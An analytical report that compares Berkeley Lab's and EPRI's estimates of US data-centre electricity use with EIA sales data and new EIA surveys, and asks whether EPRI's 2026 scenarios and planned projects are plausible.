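No one meters the electricity use of all US data centres, so it is uncertain which of EPRI's four 2024 scenarios demand has followed. In Berkeley Lab's model, demand grows faster from 2025 than in any of them. National electricity sales are consistent with growth at EPRI's highest rate, but only just consistent with growth at Berkeley Lab's.

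### What is metered and what is modelled

Utilities meter the data centres they serve, but they report their sales to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) under broad headings such as residential, commercial and industrial, with no separate heading for data centres.

Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon's power use to 23%* (2026) cites the utility Dominion's estimate that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. EPRI's four scenarios imply 27% to 31% for the whole of Virginia that year. Dominion's figure falls within that range but covers only its own customers, so it can't show which scenario is closest. In Oregon, analysts put data centres' share of electricity use at about 23% in 2025, up from about 3% in 2015.

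Fortune also describes a Harvard-led study that estimated 82 TWh a year for 403 hyperscale sites. That is less than half of Berkeley Lab's national total for 2024, but the study leaves out smaller data centres and any large ones the researchers could not verify. They calculated the figure from power capacity, not meter readings.

In March 2026, EIA launched three voluntary pilot surveys of data-centre operators and identified 196 companies to ask, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). Its administrator wrote in April that EIA would run more pilots in at least three other states as steps towards a mandatory national survey. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results from the pilots by late November.

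EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November 2026. It would cover data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity, and EIA expects about 1,400 respondents. The survey would run in 2027 and collect data for 2026, giving the first national total based on operators' own figures. EIA did not state in its notice whether companies would have to respond. Utilities may also have to report on computing sites. According to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, Congress passed a bill on 1 December that requires EIA to add these sites to Form 861, on which utilities report their sales.

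### Modelled use since 2023

Until EIA has results, Berkeley Lab's model is the most detailed estimate of national use. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, 14% more than in 2023. They estimate growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026.

| Year | Berkeley Lab 2026 (TWh) | EPRI 2024, Higher (TWh) | Gap (TWh) | Basis of Berkeley Lab's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 168 | 152 | 16 | Modelled from past shipments |
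| 2024 | 192 | 175 | 17 | Modelled from past shipments |
| 2025 | 234 | 201 | 33 | Partly projected |
| 2026 | 302 | 231 | 71 | Wholly projected |

In 2024, Berkeley Lab's figure grew at close to the 15% a year of EPRI's Higher scenario, and it was above EPRI's that year only because it started from a higher 2023 level. After 2024, Berkeley Lab's faster growth widens the gap, which reaches 71 TWh in 2026. If the Higher scenario had started from Berkeley Lab's 2023 level of 168 TWh, it would have reached 256 TWh in 2026, so the starting level accounts for 25 TWh of that year's gap and faster growth accounts for the other 46 TWh.

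Berkeley Lab's figure for 2026 is already above the 296 TWh in EPRI's High scenario for 2030. It is about 7% of US electricity use, compared with 6.8% in that scenario.

The 2025 and 2026 figures are much less certain than the 2024 figure. Smith and colleagues had shipment data for only the first three quarters of 2025, and their 2026 figure depends on forecasts of what companies will buy. Older estimates can change too. Berkeley Lab's figure for 2023 was 176 TWh before its 2026 corrections.

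### A check against electricity sales

EIA's figures for commercial electricity sales offer a rough test of these estimates, because they cover most data centres, along with shops, offices and schools. Commercial sales reached a record 1,493 TWh in 2025, according to EnergyNow (2026). Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports that EIA put the sector's growth at 2.9% in 2025 and, in its October outlook, forecast 3.7% for 2026. Converting these rates to terawatt-hours lets us compare them with the growth in each data-centre estimate.

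| Increase over the previous year (TWh) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All commercial sales, EIA | 42 | 55 (forecast) |
| Data centres, Berkeley Lab | 42 | 68 |
| Data centres, EPRI's Higher scenario | 26 | 30 |

If Berkeley Lab is right about 2025, data centres accounted for all the growth in commercial electricity sales that year. That is possible, since US electricity use outside data centres fell slightly between 2018 and 2023. For Berkeley Lab to be right about 2026 too, other commercial use would have to fall by about 13 TWh, or 1%. This is harder to believe, because EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published in November, attributes part of the year's rise in generation to a hot summer, which would normally increase the use of air conditioning in shops and offices. Commercial sales may also include cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out, and any growth in mining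 would mean that the remaining customers used even less.

Some data centres may be missing from the commercial figures. Utilities may class some as industrial customers, but even the entire forecast rise in industrial sales in 2026, about 12 TWh, would only just close the gap. Others generate their own electricity, which may never appear in a utility's sales. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) note that a significant number of sites are developing on-site power. EIA's national totals show little sign of this so far. The November outlook puts generation outside the electric power sector at about 150 TWh in both 2025 and 2026. However, EIA may count some on-site plants as part of the power sector, especially if a separate company owns them.

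Another possibility is that Berkeley Lab's 2026 figure is too high, perhaps because it assumes that every custom AI chip shipped worldwide goes to the United States. EIA's modelling also suggests a lower level, with servers alone using 7% of commercial electricity in 2025, or about 105 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute 31% of data-centre electricity in 2024 to cooling and other infrastructure and 4.5% to networks, which leaves 64.5% for servers and storage. On that split, Berkeley Lab's 234 TWh for 2025 would require storage to use about 46 TWh, nearly half as much as the servers. But EIA's estimate also comes from a model, so it can't establish which figure is right.

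EPRI's Higher scenario fits the sales figures easily. It would leave other commercial use growing by a little over 1% in 2025 and about 2% in 2026. Sales data therefore can't show whether data-centre use grew by 15% or 22% in 2025, but they make growth of 29% in 2026 look high. But EIA's forecast has been moving towards Berkeley Lab's. Its May forecast implied that commercial sales would rise by only 34 TWh in 2026.

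### The February 2026 scenarios

EPRI previously relied on a national growth rate. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from state-level data on data centres that were operating, under construction or planned, and assumes that a share of the unfinished projects will be running by 2030.

| 2026 scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
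|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

EPRI now estimates that data centres used 177 to 192 TWh in 2024 and will use roughly 380 to 790 TWh in 2030. From the middle of the 2024 estimate, that is growth of about 13% a year in the Low scenario and 27% in the High one. The Low scenario assumes that about three-quarters of the projects in advanced planning are cancelled or late, but its 2030 figure is still close to the top of EPRI's May 2024 range, which was 404 TWh, or 9.1% of US electricity, in the Higher scenario.

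Working from actual projects also changes the projections for individual states. In the Medium scenario, data centres pass 20% of electricity use in Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming. EPRI puts Virginia's share at 39% to 57% in its brief on the study and at 41% to 59% in its FAQs, compared with 46% in the 2024 Higher scenario.

EPRI says it raised its range because announced projects and construction had surged over the previous 18 months, especially for large AI sites. It now attributes 15% to 25% of data-centre electricity to AI, up from 10% to 20% in 2024. The change of method probably also contributed, because the old formula could not include data centres already under construction.

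The new method also depends heavily on an assumption about how much electricity each site will use. EPRI puts the computing capacity of US data centres at 35 to 44 GW in 2024 and 56 to 132 GW in 2030. Its energy estimates imply that average use was about 53% of capacity in 2024, based on the midpoints of the capacity and energy ranges, and will be 77% in the Low scenario for 2030 and 68% in the High one. If the ratio stayed at 53%, the same data centres would use only about 260 to 610 TWh in 2030.

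Some increase is plausible because data centres take several years to reach full use, so many sites that had recently opened in 2024 were probably still filling up, and large AI sites may run more steadily than older ones. But because the US is building so quickly, it will have many half-filled sites in 2030 too. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres use only about 50% of the grid connection capacity they request. This is a different measure of capacity, but it also gives reason to doubt that use will rise as fast as data centres are built.

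### The "60% higher" claim

Both ends of EPRI's range have nearly doubled since the May 2024 paper, the bottom from 196 to 380 TWh and the top from 404 to 790 TWh. Wilson and colleagues describe the new range as "60% higher than prior EPRI scenarios", which does not match the increase from that paper.

The claim is much closer to the scenarios EPRI published in October 2024, which used average growth rates of 6%, 12% and 18% a year. Growing the 152.1 TWh base for seven years at the lowest and highest rates gives 229 and 484 TWh in 2030. EPRI's 2026 range is 66% higher at the bottom and 63% higher at the top. The October scenarios also counted cryptocurrency mining, and a slightly larger base would bring both percentages closer to 60%.

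EPRI's charts support this explanation. A slide by Scott (2026), in *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, compares the new scenarios with Low, Medium and High scenarios labelled "EPRI (2024)". The October paper also had three scenarios, while the May paper had four. EPRI lists the two papers as separate analyses.

If "60% higher" is relative to the October range, EPRI has raised its range twice. The October range was already 17% to 20% above May's, in part because it included cryptocurrency mining. Readers who apply the 60% to May's well-known range of 4.6% to 9.1% would therefore underestimate how far EPRI's projections have moved. However, the near-doubling since May overstates the change for conventional data centres, since some of the added electricity is for mining.

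### Will the planned projects be built?

One reason to doubt the new range is that some requests on the list of projects are duplicates, and announcing a project costs far less than building it. EPRI itself warns that announced capacity is an indicator of what is in the pipeline, not a forecast of near-term peak demand.

EPRI allows for duplicate and speculative proposals. Even its High scenario leaves out 70% of the projects in early planning, where most such proposals probably are. Its Low scenario depends mainly on sites already under construction, which are much more likely to be finished than those whose developers have only requested a grid connection. The High scenario is harder to defend, because every project in advanced planning would have to open by 2030.

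Smith and colleagues calculate that meeting their central projection would require 17.4 GW of new grid connections a year between 2024 and 2030. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) expects a transmission shortage to limit how much of the forecast demand the grid can meet. US companies built 888 miles of high-voltage lines in 2024, but a Department of Energy study had indicated a need for about 5,000 miles a year.

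Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, and EPRI counts that electricity too. But Scott reports that manufacturers have sold out of large gas turbines until late in the decade, although production of smaller units is expanding to serve data centres. Permits are another obstacle, particularly where residents oppose a project. EPRI names permitting, labour and supply chains among its main uncertainties.

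The supply of AI chips is a useful check because it avoids the double counting that can occur when a developer announces the same data centre in several places. Berkeley Lab's shipment-based range for 2030, 521 to 843 TWh, is higher than EPRI's at both ends, so expected chip shipments don't suggest that EPRI has counted too many buildings. But the two methods are not fully independent, because chip orders and building plans both depend on spending by the same few technology companies. If those companies cut their budgets, both projections will be too high.

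More efficient servers could also reduce demand, but they would take time to spread. EPRI's Tom Wilson told E&E News that a much more efficient server would have to "scale up really rapidly" to make much difference through 2028 (*Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*). Such a server could still affect the 2030 total in the two years after that.

A list of projects can also be too short. Developers can build a large data centre in as little as a year, so by February 2026 they may not have announced all those that will open in 2030. Grid Strategies writes that utilities' growth forecast "may be an overestimate…or an underestimate".

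### What it would take to return to the 2024 range

The top of EPRI's 2024 range for 2030 is 404 TWh. To stay within that limit, data centres' electricity use would have to grow much more slowly than Berkeley Lab's recent estimates show. It could grow by at most 11.5% a year from 234 TWh in 2025, or 7.5% a year from 302 TWh in 2026. Smith and colleagues project growth of about 21% a year after 2026.

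At 7.5%, data centres would add about 25 TWh a year on average, whereas Berkeley Lab projects an increase of 68 TWh in 2026 alone. Using fewer chips would slow growth to 25 TWh a year only if the cut were very large. In Berkeley Lab's scenario with 15% fewer AI accelerators, use still reaches 578 TWh.

The required slowdown is smaller if the 2026 estimate is too high. If Berkeley Lab's figure for 2025 is right and data centres account for all of the growth EIA forecasts in commercial sales for 2026, they would use about 289 TWh that year and could then grow by 8.7% a year. If they accounted for only three-quarters of commercial growth in both 2025 and 2026, they would use about 265 TWh in 2026 and could then grow by about 11% a year.
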